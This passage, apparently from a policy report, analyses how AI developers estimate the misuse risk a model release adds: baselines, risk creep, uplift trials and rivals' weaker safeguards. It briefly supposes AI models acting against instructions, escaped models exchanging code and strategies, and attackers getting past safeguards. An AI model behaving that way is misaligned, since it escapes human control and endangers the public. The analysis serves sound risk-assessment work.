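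Suppose, for example, that groups can seek the model's help by two routes. They can use the ordinary chatbot, with a 5% chance of success, or steal the account of a customer whom the developer has exempted from the classifiers, with a 4% chance. All ten groups choose the chatbot. The developer has the resources either to cut the chatbot figure to 1% or to cut both figures to 3%.

| Catastrophes a year that the release adds | If groups stay with the chatbot | If groups choose the better route |
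|---|---|---|
| No new spending | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Chatbot cut to 1% | 0.0004 | 0.0016 |
| Both routes cut to 3% | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

An analyst who assumed that attackers wouldn't react would spend all the money on securing the chatbot and expect to remove four-fifths of the added risk. The attackers would then switch to stolen accounts, and the spending would remove only a fifth of the added risk. Splitting the money between the two routes is the better choice, but a calculation that assumes attackers won't react ranks it second.

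Supporters of the formula replied that small invented examples like this one do not prove that the alternatives would work for terrorism analysis at full scale. The critics answered that the examples only had to refute the supporters' general claim that the formula was a useful guide to spending on defence, and one counterexample is enough for that. The critics also pointed out that terrorists might learn of the defenders' risk estimates and change their plans, and that experts have a poor record of forecasting political events and conflicts.

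The critics have the stronger argument about ranking defences, but the supporters' complaint has some merit. To predict an attacker's best response, a defender needs to know what the attacker wants, knows and can afford. An analyst who has to guess the number of groups will have to guess these too. For a developer, the most practical lesson is probably to recalculate the number of attempts and the access figure for each release option, because attackers may behave differently under each.

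### Published models of AI risk

Two groups have published methods for estimating AI risk in this stepwise way, and they made nearly opposite choices about precision.

Wisakanto and her co-authors, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. They argue that assessors can't divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, and that the system may fail in ways no one has listed. They therefore ask assessors to trace paths from a system's abilities to harm in society, and to rate each path's likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering perhaps an order of magnitude. Assessors must also record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

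Their formula for a harmful scenario multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. It has no separate term for safeguards or for what attackers could do without the model. This works for estimating absolute risk, which is the framework's aim, but less well for estimating how much risk a release adds. The bands have the same limitation. In the ten-group example, a band from 0.01 to 0.1 would include all three situations, even the one with no safeguards. The bands honestly express how little anyone knows, but an assessor who used only them could not see the effect of the developer's decision.

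SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, puts numbers on each step instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine types of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. The second paper measures harm in dollars, and most of these attacks fall far short of a catastrophe, but the steps are similar to those already described. For each type, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

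Their most fully documented case is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and lock a company's data and demand payment. Assuming AI gives attackers no real help, they estimate that ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attack and about $0.8 million in damage per success, for a total of $102 million in damage a year. They compared this with what criminals earn and found the implied ransom income, about $210,000 a year per gang member before costs, plausible.

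To estimate the effect of AI, they tied each step to tests of hacking ability. They named a test task and asked experts to suppose that it was the hardest one an AI system could solve. The experts then estimated, for example, the probability that a criminal group with full access to that system would break into a company's network. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine took part. For every question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and answered again. This procedure, known as the IDEA protocol, is meant to reduce overconfidence.

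The work took weeks or months because each expert had to answer 50 such questions for one type of attack. For the other eight types, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible ones.

They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware case, with AI systems as capable as the best of October 2025. The table gives the results for some of the inputs and for the total.

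| Ransomware against smaller companies, with AI | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 | 4 to 58 |
| Attacks per group per year | 215 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 66% | 18% to 93% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.7 million | $0.3 million to $1.8 million |
| Total damage per year | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |

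None of the inputs shown has a range wider than about 16-fold, but the uncertainties multiply across the steps, so the top of the range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom.

The $102 million and $103 million figures are different kinds of estimate, so the $1 million gap between them doesn't show how much damage AI adds each year. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is almost certainly much higher. Murray and colleagues compare averages, and find that AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine types of attack.

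Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. One explanation the paper gives is that the simulated experts thought current AI tools might mislead or slow down such attackers. The other is that they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the no-AI estimate, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. Part of the apparent benefit of AI is therefore a statistical artifact of the change in the estimators' uncertainty.

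The ransomware case is the only one where human and simulated experts can be compared. Their probability estimates mostly agreed, with an average gap of less than 6%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the rise in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. If the same pattern holds for the other types of attack, the published results are too low. However, the human estimates aren't fully reliable. One expert estimated a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the figure provided.

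The SaferAI estimates are limited in what they can show about a single developer. They compare a world with capable AI to a world without it, so the difference covers every developer's models. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities, as in the bottom row of the first table in the ten-group example. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply by the chance of getting past the safeguards, which they say they left out because determined attackers could already get past most of them. This factor should multiply only the extra risk from AI. In the ten-group example, a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards reduces the extra risk from 0.040 to 0.002. Multiplying the full risk of 0.050 by 5% would give 0.0025, which is lower than the 0.010 risk with no model at all.

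The limitation Cox identified remains. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, and that they don't model this link. They do ask their experts to consider whether AI would draw in less skilled attackers, so the estimates include some of this effect. But the experts estimate it directly, and their estimate doesn't change when a developer strengthens its safeguards. Murray and colleagues also leave out any improvement in companies' defences because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster.

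The researchers divide the change in risk among their four factors using Shapley shares on a logarithmic scale, where the effects of multiplied factors add up with no interaction term left over. In the ten-group example, this method would assign the release 21% of the rise from 0.010 to 0.024, between the 14% and 29% that the two orders of counting give. The choice of scale is a convention, as any other rule for dividing the change would be.

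Murray and colleagues argue that putting numbers on risk is useful partly because events can prove the numbers wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't rise, the risk model needs fixing. This test works for ransomware, which has thousands of attempts a year, but much less well for catastrophes. In the ten-group example, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 30 years is 74% without the AI model and 70% with the guarded AI model, so 30 years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence about whether the release had added risk. Even if every group had the AI model's help, the chance would be 22%.

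SaferAI's researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and think the models are more useful for relative questions, such as which defences to build first. Cox objected to that use. A ranking of defences can be the reverse of the correct one if attackers respond to the defences, so these models would have to include how defences affect attackers' choices before anyone relied on them to rank defences.

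## Choosing the baseline for added risk

The ten-group example compared releasing a model with having no such model at all. With another comparison, the marginal risk would have been different even though every probability stayed the same, so a full statement of it names the baseline, B:

marginal risk relative to B = risk if the developer goes ahead − risk in baseline B

The claim "this release adds little risk" doesn't specify a baseline. It can be true compared with the models already on the market but false compared with a world without AI, and a reader can't tell which comparison the developer means.

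### Four possible baselines

The policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines for AI, including human performance on the same task. Four matter most for catastrophic misuse: no AI, AI as of 2023, the developer's previous model, and the strongest models now available from anyone.

Suppose again that ten groups try to cause a catastrophe each year, and that without AI they would together cause an average of 0.010 catastrophes a year. Suppose also that attackers always use the most helpful model they can get, and that a developer releases the most helpful model so far. With this model available, the groups would cause an average of 0.020 catastrophes a year, regardless of which older models are also available.

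| Baseline | Catastrophes a year in the baseline | Added by the new model | Question the difference helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.010 | 0.010 | How much more dangerous is the world with AI this strong? |
| AI as of 2023 | 0.011 | 0.009 | How much has newer AI added since developers began writing safety frameworks? |
| The developer's previous model | 0.014 | 0.006 | How far has this developer's own product moved? |
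| The strongest models now available | 0.018 | 0.002 | What would change if the developer held the model back? |

The same model doubles the risk relative to no AI and raises it by 11% relative to the strongest models now available.

A developer deciding whether to release a model today needs the last row. Holding the model back would prevent 0.002 catastrophes a year, not 0.010, because attackers would use the next best model instead.

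The last row is much less useful for separating the developer's part in the risk from everyone else's, because its baseline of 0.018 includes risk from the developer's own earlier releases. Suppose there were no rivals, and the developer's past models had raised the figure from 0.010 to 0.018. The developer could still truthfully report that the new model adds 0.002. The earlier increase of 0.008 would look like background risk, as the threat from attackers does, although the developer's own decisions caused it.

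A developer can easily compare a new model with its previous one, since it has both and can give them the same tests. The comparison can reveal a sudden jump in ability. But if rivals already sell something better than the old model, the comparison overestimates how much risk the developer would avoid by withholding the new one. It also doesn't show whether the old model was acceptable.

The first row is simpler for a model that acts against instructions. Murray and colleagues point out that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline risk without AI. The marginal risk of misbehaviour relative to no AI is therefore the whole risk.

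### From open models to safety frameworks

The idea spread in AI policy during a dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that much of the dispute came from people making different comparisons without saying so. For example, some researchers warned that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, while others replied that the same information was already on the internet.

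Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst first names the threat and the kind of attacker, then describes the risk that exists without open models, and then the defences already in place. The remaining steps are to look for evidence of the risk that open models add, judge how easily defenders could respond to it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that the studies weren't necessarily wrong, but didn't establish an increase in risk by themselves.

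They also tried the framework on two kinds of misuse. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, partly because tools for this had long been available to attackers and defenders. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable, because anyone could adapt an open model to depict a specific person. Both judgements concern the open models of early 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones.

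In Kapoor and colleagues' framework, the baseline for open models can be older technology, closed models, or a hypothetical alternative such as releasing the same model in a more restricted way. A developer choosing between publishing weights and selling access needs the last comparison, which has to allow for users who get around the restricted version's safeguards. The framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of, so Kapoor and colleagues did not consider it a complete basis for release decisions.

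Developers then wrote marginal risk into their own rules, so each could pick its own baseline. Michael Chen and Jide Alaga reviewed these rules in a 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (also titled *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*). They distinguish two types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chatbots were already popular in 2023, so the label "pre-AI" is slightly inaccurate, but this makes little difference if those chatbots gave attackers little help.

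They found that developers did not consistently specify which type they used, and they first recommend that developers do so. They also recommend that developers be more open about the factors that contribute to risk and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow because no single developer controls total risk.

The Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members' frameworks in June 2025 and also found varied approaches. Anthropic's framework, for example, used a fixed baseline at one stage and a moving one at another. Anthropic assessed a model against a fixed 2023 baseline before counting safeguards, but could reconsider the safeguards if a rival's were weaker.

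The wording of a baseline can greatly change the estimate of added risk. Williams and colleagues reproduce two examples, which Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025. Microsoft considered what a model adds "over and above currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models", which is a post-AI baseline, at least for open models. Amazon asked whether a model would help attackers significantly more than "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". The mention of internet search suggests a pre-AI baseline, but a rival's chatbot is also an existing tool, and Williams and colleagues think the phrase might cover other models. For the hypothetical release in the table, the added risk is 0.010 under one reading of Amazon's phrase and 0.002 under the other.

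Words like "existing" and "currently available" also refer to whatever is on the market when someone applies the policy, so the baseline changes over time. A company could leave its policy unchanged for three years and still permit a much more dangerous model at the end than at the start.

### How small increases add up

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1.0%, and the industry releases five models in sequence, each raising the risk by 20% over the level just before its release. Every developer applies the same test, which allows a release to raise the risk by at most 25% over that level.

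| Release | Risk afterwards | Increase over the last level | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 1.44% | 20% | 44% |
| Third | 1.73% | 20% | 73% |
| Fourth | 2.07% | 20% | 107% |
| Fifth | 2.49% | 20% | 149% |

All five releases pass, and the risk ends up at about 2.5%. If the developers had measured the 25% from the starting level instead, the second release would have failed.

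The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep". It adds that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model, making the next few models look safer than they are. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be valuable, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make total risk grow exponentially. In the example, the risk doubles about every four releases and passes 6% after ten. A limit in percentage points would slow this growth. If each release added 0.20 points, the risk would reach 2.0% after five releases.

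The same paper objects most strongly to developers who justify each open-weights release by comparing it with their last one. Singling out open-weights releases makes sense because a developer that notices the drift can withdraw a model it sells as a service, but it can't withdraw published weights.

A percentage test also has a loophole. A single model that raised the risk from 1.0% to 1.44% would fail, but the developer could reach the same risk without failing by releasing a halfway version first. This could happen unintentionally, because developers already release updates often, and more frequent releases mean smaller steps.

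European transport regulation has a stricter rule, known as GAMAB, which Williams and colleagues mention as a precedent for marginal risk. It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so risk can't build up through a series of small increases. AI developers would find the rule hard to meet for misuse, because a more capable model usually gives attackers at least a little more help, and better safeguards would have to offset all of it.

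The 20% figure is hypothetical, and real releases may add less risk or none. Defences may also improve. If better outbreak detection halved the risk at some point during the five releases, the final figure would be 1.24% instead of 2.49%, even though each release still added 20%. A developer that only compares each release with the one before it can't tell which total is correct.

### What a laboratory trial can measure

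Researchers can measure a difference from a baseline by giving one group the baseline tools, giving another group the same tools plus AI, and comparing their results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report on their trial, which they describe as the largest and longest of this kind in a physical laboratory.

They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that together model how a biologist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but didn't explain how to reach them, and the people who scored the samples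 didn't know which group each sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured uplift before safeguards.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The measured effect of AI was therefore to lower the completion rate by 1.4 percentage points.

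Nine successes are too few to show either that AI made people less likely to succeed or that it made no difference. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data. AI could have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Applying this range to the ten groups' 0.010 catastrophes a year gives between 0.0024 and 0.026 a year.

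Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, rising to 73% if AI had tripled the odds.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

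These results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models gave novices anything like the fivefold increase in success that the ten-group example assumed. They don't rule out such an increase for skilled groups, which the trial didn't study, or for later models. The trial ended in August 2025, and GPT-5, its newest OpenAI model, was available for only about the last two weeks. Models have improved since then, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

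The result also depends on what the researchers chose to measure. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in this trial, and it had greatly improved the written attack plans in Anthropic's own trial. The two trials had different participants and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that help with planning carries over only partly to hands-on work. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

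The trial's baseline was the internet without AI, so it is evidence about the first row of the table of baselines. It covers three companies' models together and can't show what one new model adds to those already available. To measure that, researchers would have to give the control group today's best models, and the difference between the groups would probably be much smaller. Suppose the success rate rose from 5% to 6%, a 20% increase like each step in the drift example. A trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting the increase from all five steps together, from 5% to about 12%, would take about 220 people in each group. Researchers could therefore measure the accumulated change fairly well even if they couldn't measure any single step.

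A no-AI baseline is also hard to enforce, and will probably get harder. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines as well as chatbots, and four people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. As more AI-written text appears online, blocking AI tools will no longer keep AI out of the control group.

### Current baselines, fixed baselines, or both

Supporters of current baselines argue that a developer can only decide what to do next. They say that holding back a model deprives customers and researchers of its benefits, so the developer should know how much doing so would reduce risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed standard could put developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that developers may not be able to keep to it without industry-wide rules.

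Critics reply that this reasoning excuses everyone. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical biology laboratory so badly secured that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Other leaky laboratories would not make that 1% any smaller, and few people would accept their existence as an excuse.

A baseline that includes models already available can justifiably lead a developer to greatly reduce its estimate of the misuse risk it adds, because an attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere gains little from one more model. The baseline shouldn't do the same to the estimate for sabotage, in which the developer's own model acts against instructions and could cause a disaster. A rival's equally dangerous model does little to reduce that added risk.

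There is an exception when the total risk is extremely high. A participant in the discussion of *marginal risk is bs* gave the example of three developers with an independent 80% chance each. If that is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the first two create a combined risk of 96%, and the third adds only 3.2 percentage points. A current baseline would then make a very reckless developer look almost harmless. At 1% each, the third would add 0.98 points, almost its full 1%, so the effect is negligible at the levels of risk developers usually claim.

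The main argument for a fixed baseline is that it shows accumulation, but developers need to define it carefully. "Compared with 2023" can mean compared with the world as it was in 2023, or compared with today's world if it had only 2023's AI. Suppose the number of groups has risen from ten to twenty since then, for reasons unrelated to AI. The figure was 0.011 in 2023. Today it would be 0.022 with only 2023's AI, and it is 0.040 with the new model. The increase is 0.029 on the first meaning and 0.018 on the second. The extra groups account for the difference of 0.011, which AI developers aren't responsible for. The Frontier Model Forum objects that static standards ignore changes in threats that have nothing to do with AI, which is a fair objection only to the first meaning.

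Publishing both figures seems an obvious compromise. It would require little work beyond making the estimates, and it would prevent the main misunderstanding, because a reader who saw "20% above the current level, 149% above the starting level" could hardly miss the drift. A developer would also have to admit how much of its current-baseline figure was guesswork, because measuring a single step would take a very large trial.

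Publishing both figures would not settle which developers should hold back to keep the total risk under a limit. Suppose all five developers in the drift example publish them, and everyone agrees that 2.0% is the highest acceptable risk. The fourth release takes the total to 2.07%. Its developer could accept these figures and still object that the first three releases used up 0.73 of the 1.0 percentage point available, while it has to stop over a contribution of 0.35. The fifth developer has a stronger excuse, because the total is over the limit whether or not it releases anything.

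Limiting both the risk each release adds and the total added since a fixed date would stop the fourth release in time. But the total includes other developers' models, so each developer would need to estimate the risk from models it can't inspect. And if the total had already passed the limit, someone would have to reduce it, a situation Alaga and Chen want developers to prepare for. Assuming that each model's 20% doesn't depend on the others, any one of the four developers could bring the risk back down to 1.73% after the fourth release by withdrawing its model, but neither baseline determines which developer should.

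## When a competitor's weaker safeguards count

A developer that measures its risk against the strongest models on the market can compare safeguards in the same way. If a rival already offers an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, the developer's stricter ones may prevent very little harm. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them took rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

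The argument for relaxing safeguards has five steps:

1. A rival's model has the same dangerous capability as ours.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker.
3. Attackers will therefore use the rival's model instead of ours.
4. So relaxing our safeguards would add little risk.
5. So we may relax our safeguards.

In the ten-group example, the expected number of catastrophes a year was 0.012 with a guarded model and 0.050 with an unguarded one. If a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, and all ten groups use it, the expected number is 0.050 whatever the first developer does. The first developer's safeguards still cost money and block some honest customers, but they no longer prevent any catastrophes.

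This result depends on all ten groups switching, and on misuse being the only danger the safeguards address. The last step also needs the moral premise that a developer may do something dangerous as long as it adds little to the total. Other industries rarely accept this. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They mention a partial precedent in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add fairly little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated.

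### What the policies allow

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a narrow exception under which the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a broader clause, which GovAI describes as an "escape clause" in a footnote. Anthropic kept the clause in its May 2025 revision, and it lasted until February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced their own clauses in 2025.

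| | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | The model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security |
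| Standard of proof | None in the clause | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the situation | None in the clause |
| What the developer may relax | Its required safeguards | Its safeguards in that area of capability | Its recommended security levels |
| Conditions | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in arguing for US regulation | Overall risk must not meaningfully increase; OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to show it | None in the clause |

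OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the three. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and during development as well for one with Critical capability. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework's clause on rival releases does cover Critical models, but it also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards and that OpenAI keep its own stronger than the rival's.

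A rival's model can also affect OpenAI's ordinary safeguard review. When the company's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other developers' models, using public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation and public acknowledgement only under a separate clause, so a rival's weak safeguards could make OpenAI's look sufficient without any announcement.

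Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September, but still says that some measures have much less social value if only one company takes them. The remaining clause on lowering protection is about security, meaning protecting the model weights from theft.

Meta's February 2025 framework defines its critical threshold so that a model reaches it only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this definition could place two equally dangerous models below the threshold, because the scenario could occur with either one alone. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

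OpenAI may revise or drop its clause. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised an approach that would extend beyond the current framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described this as a rewrite of the company's core safety document. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes new safety reviews at each stage from training to release. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework yet, so the April 2025 clause remains the latest public wording.

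### Would attackers switch?

Williams and colleagues give three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay the same when a developer lowers its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival's. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

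Attackers may not know which model would help them most and may use a famous one. Switching between two chatbots is usually easy, but running a downloaded model takes suitable computers and some technical skill. The next table shows what happens in the ten-group example if some groups stay with the first developer's model for either reason.

| Groups that use the unguarded rival | Catastrophes a year if we keep our safeguards | If we drop them | Added by dropping them |
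|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0 |
| Nine | 0.0462 | 0.0500 | 0.0038 |
| Six | 0.0348 | 0.0500 | 0.0152 |
| None | 0.0120 | 0.0500 | 0.0380 |

If just one group in ten stays with the developer's model instead of switching to the rival's, dropping the safeguards adds 0.0038 catastrophes a year. That is almost twice the 0.002 that releasing the guarded model added when there was no rival. So the claim that most attackers would switch is too weak to support the argument.

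If the rival has weak safeguards rather than none, attackers can try both models. Suppose each group has a 50% chance of getting past the rival's safeguards and a 5% chance of getting past ours, and that success with one model doesn't affect the odds with the other. The two models together then lead to 0.031 catastrophes a year. If we lower our safeguards to the rival's level, each group gets a second 50% chance, and the figure rises to 0.040. Lowering our safeguards would add no risk only if every group that could then get past them could already get past the rival's. Nobody can tell whether that is true by comparing the two models' average scores.

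A rival's weak safeguards can even be a reason to keep ours strong, because attackers can combine the two models. In the earlier pathogen example, a group without help had a 0.1% chance of completing every stage. Suppose the rival's model doubles the chance of obtaining the pathogen, and ours multiplies the chance of growing enough of it by 2.5. A group's chance of success would then be 0.20% with only the rival's model, 0.25% with only ours, and 0.50% with both. Our model's help would add 0.15 percentage points if the rival's model didn't exist, but 0.30 points if attackers already had it. Two models with the same overall danger rating could easily have different strengths like these.

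### What a developer can know about its rivals

A developer first has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own and less well protected. Developers struggle to determine how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections without having determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. To assess a rival's model, a developer would often have to rely on public claims, which may come from different tests or exaggerate the model's abilities.

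The rival's safeguards are probably harder to judge than its model's abilities. An outsider can send a chatbot dangerous requests and count the refusals, but can't see whether anyone is monitoring the account or what the developer filtered out of the training data. Companies may also keep their safeguards secret so that attackers can't study them. Williams and colleagues say that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, and that competitive pressure could bias them towards underestimating a rival's. Companies have sometimes cooperated on evaluations, which could help.

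Recent statements by OpenAI suggest that this is still a problem. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a proposal by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for shared limits on AI capability. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare. The company also cited its pause in training as a safety decision it had made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Under its framework, OpenAI would have to know this about at least one rival before it could relax its own safeguards.

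Several small doubts can also add up to a large one. A developer that is 80% sure that the rival's model is equally capable, 80% sure that its safeguards are weaker and 80% sure that attackers would switch is only about 51% sure of all three, if the doubts are independent. If dropping the safeguards adds the full 0.038 catastrophes a year when any of the three is false, the expected addition is about 0.019, whereas a developer that relied only on its best guess, that all three are true, would estimate zero.

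### Risks that add up

The substitution argument is weak for accidents and loss of control, because no attacker is choosing between models. Suppose a rival's model carries a 1% risk of a loss-of-control catastrophe, and the developer's own model carries an independent risk of 0.1% with safeguards and 1% without them. Dropping the safeguards raises the total risk from about 1.10% to 1.99%. That is an increase of about 0.89 percentage points, compared with 0.90 if the rival's model didn't exist.

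The two risks may not be independent. If developers train their models in similar ways, the models may fail in the same circumstances, which would put the total below 1.99%. But the risks could also increase each other. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. For less extreme accidents, such as a chatbot worsening a user's mental illness, the number of people exposed matters most, and a second badly guarded model exposes its own users as well.

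Anthropic's old clause rested on the claim that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small, which would usually be false for these dangers. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should rule out most such cases if the company applies it honestly. OpenAI already lists its safeguards against malicious users separately from those against a misaligned model, so it could limit its clause to the safeguards against malicious users, but it hasn't.

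### Following a rival down

Even developers with perfect information about one another could end up with worse safeguards. If each may relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and think a single defector could trigger it quickly. They think it could also happen slowly, as small increases in risk accumulate, as in the drift example. They warn that courts might also reject the excuse that a rival was less careful, and compare it to asbestos mines each blaming the others for a worker's illness.

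OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent such a race to the bottom. It stops OpenAI from leading the race, but OpenAI could still follow closely behind a rival. Suppose OpenAI and two other developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and one of the others cuts its figure to 60%. A developer without OpenAI's condition could match that. OpenAI would have to stay above 60%, but 61% might be enough because the clause specifies no margin. If the rival then fell to 40%, OpenAI could drop to 41%.

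The requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase is a stronger limit, provided OpenAI measures the increase from the level before its first cut to safeguards, so that successive small increases don't add up unchecked. Public acknowledgement also helps because outsiders can dispute the company's reasoning. Anthropic's old clause required the company to argue for regulation rather than stay ahead of the rival. This addresses the underlying problem better, but only if the government acts.

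OpenAI now argues for a similar remedy. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's call for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". OpenAI argued in the December proposal that common standards would let companies keep developing stronger models without putting the more cautious companies at a disadvantage. If such standards were binding and inspectors could check compliance, developers would have much less reason to lower their safeguards because of a rival.

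### Security and open models

The argument is strongest for weight security when an equally capable open model already exists. A thief would gain little by stealing a model no better than a free one. Anyone can also download and test the open model, so its capabilities are much easier to verify than a closed model's, and nobody has to guess how well its owner guards the weights.

Williams and colleagues read the security commitment in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out duties under the AI Act, as permitting developers to assess security risks relative to open models. They find it less clear whether developers may do the same for safety risks, which the code covers in a separate commitment. The difference matters because safety measures include the filters that stop customers from misusing a model. The existence of an open model might justify weaker protection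 against theft, but many would-be attackers might still be unable to run that model themselves and would prefer an unfiltered chatbot.

Google DeepMind's clause is also about security, but it refers to "publicly available models" with weaker security, which could include a closed model that a rival sells as a service. An attacker would still have to steal that model's weights. If the rival's security is poor, stealing them may be easy for a state but too hard for a small criminal group, so anyone making the comparison has to specify which attacker they mean.

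### Anthropic's change of February 2026

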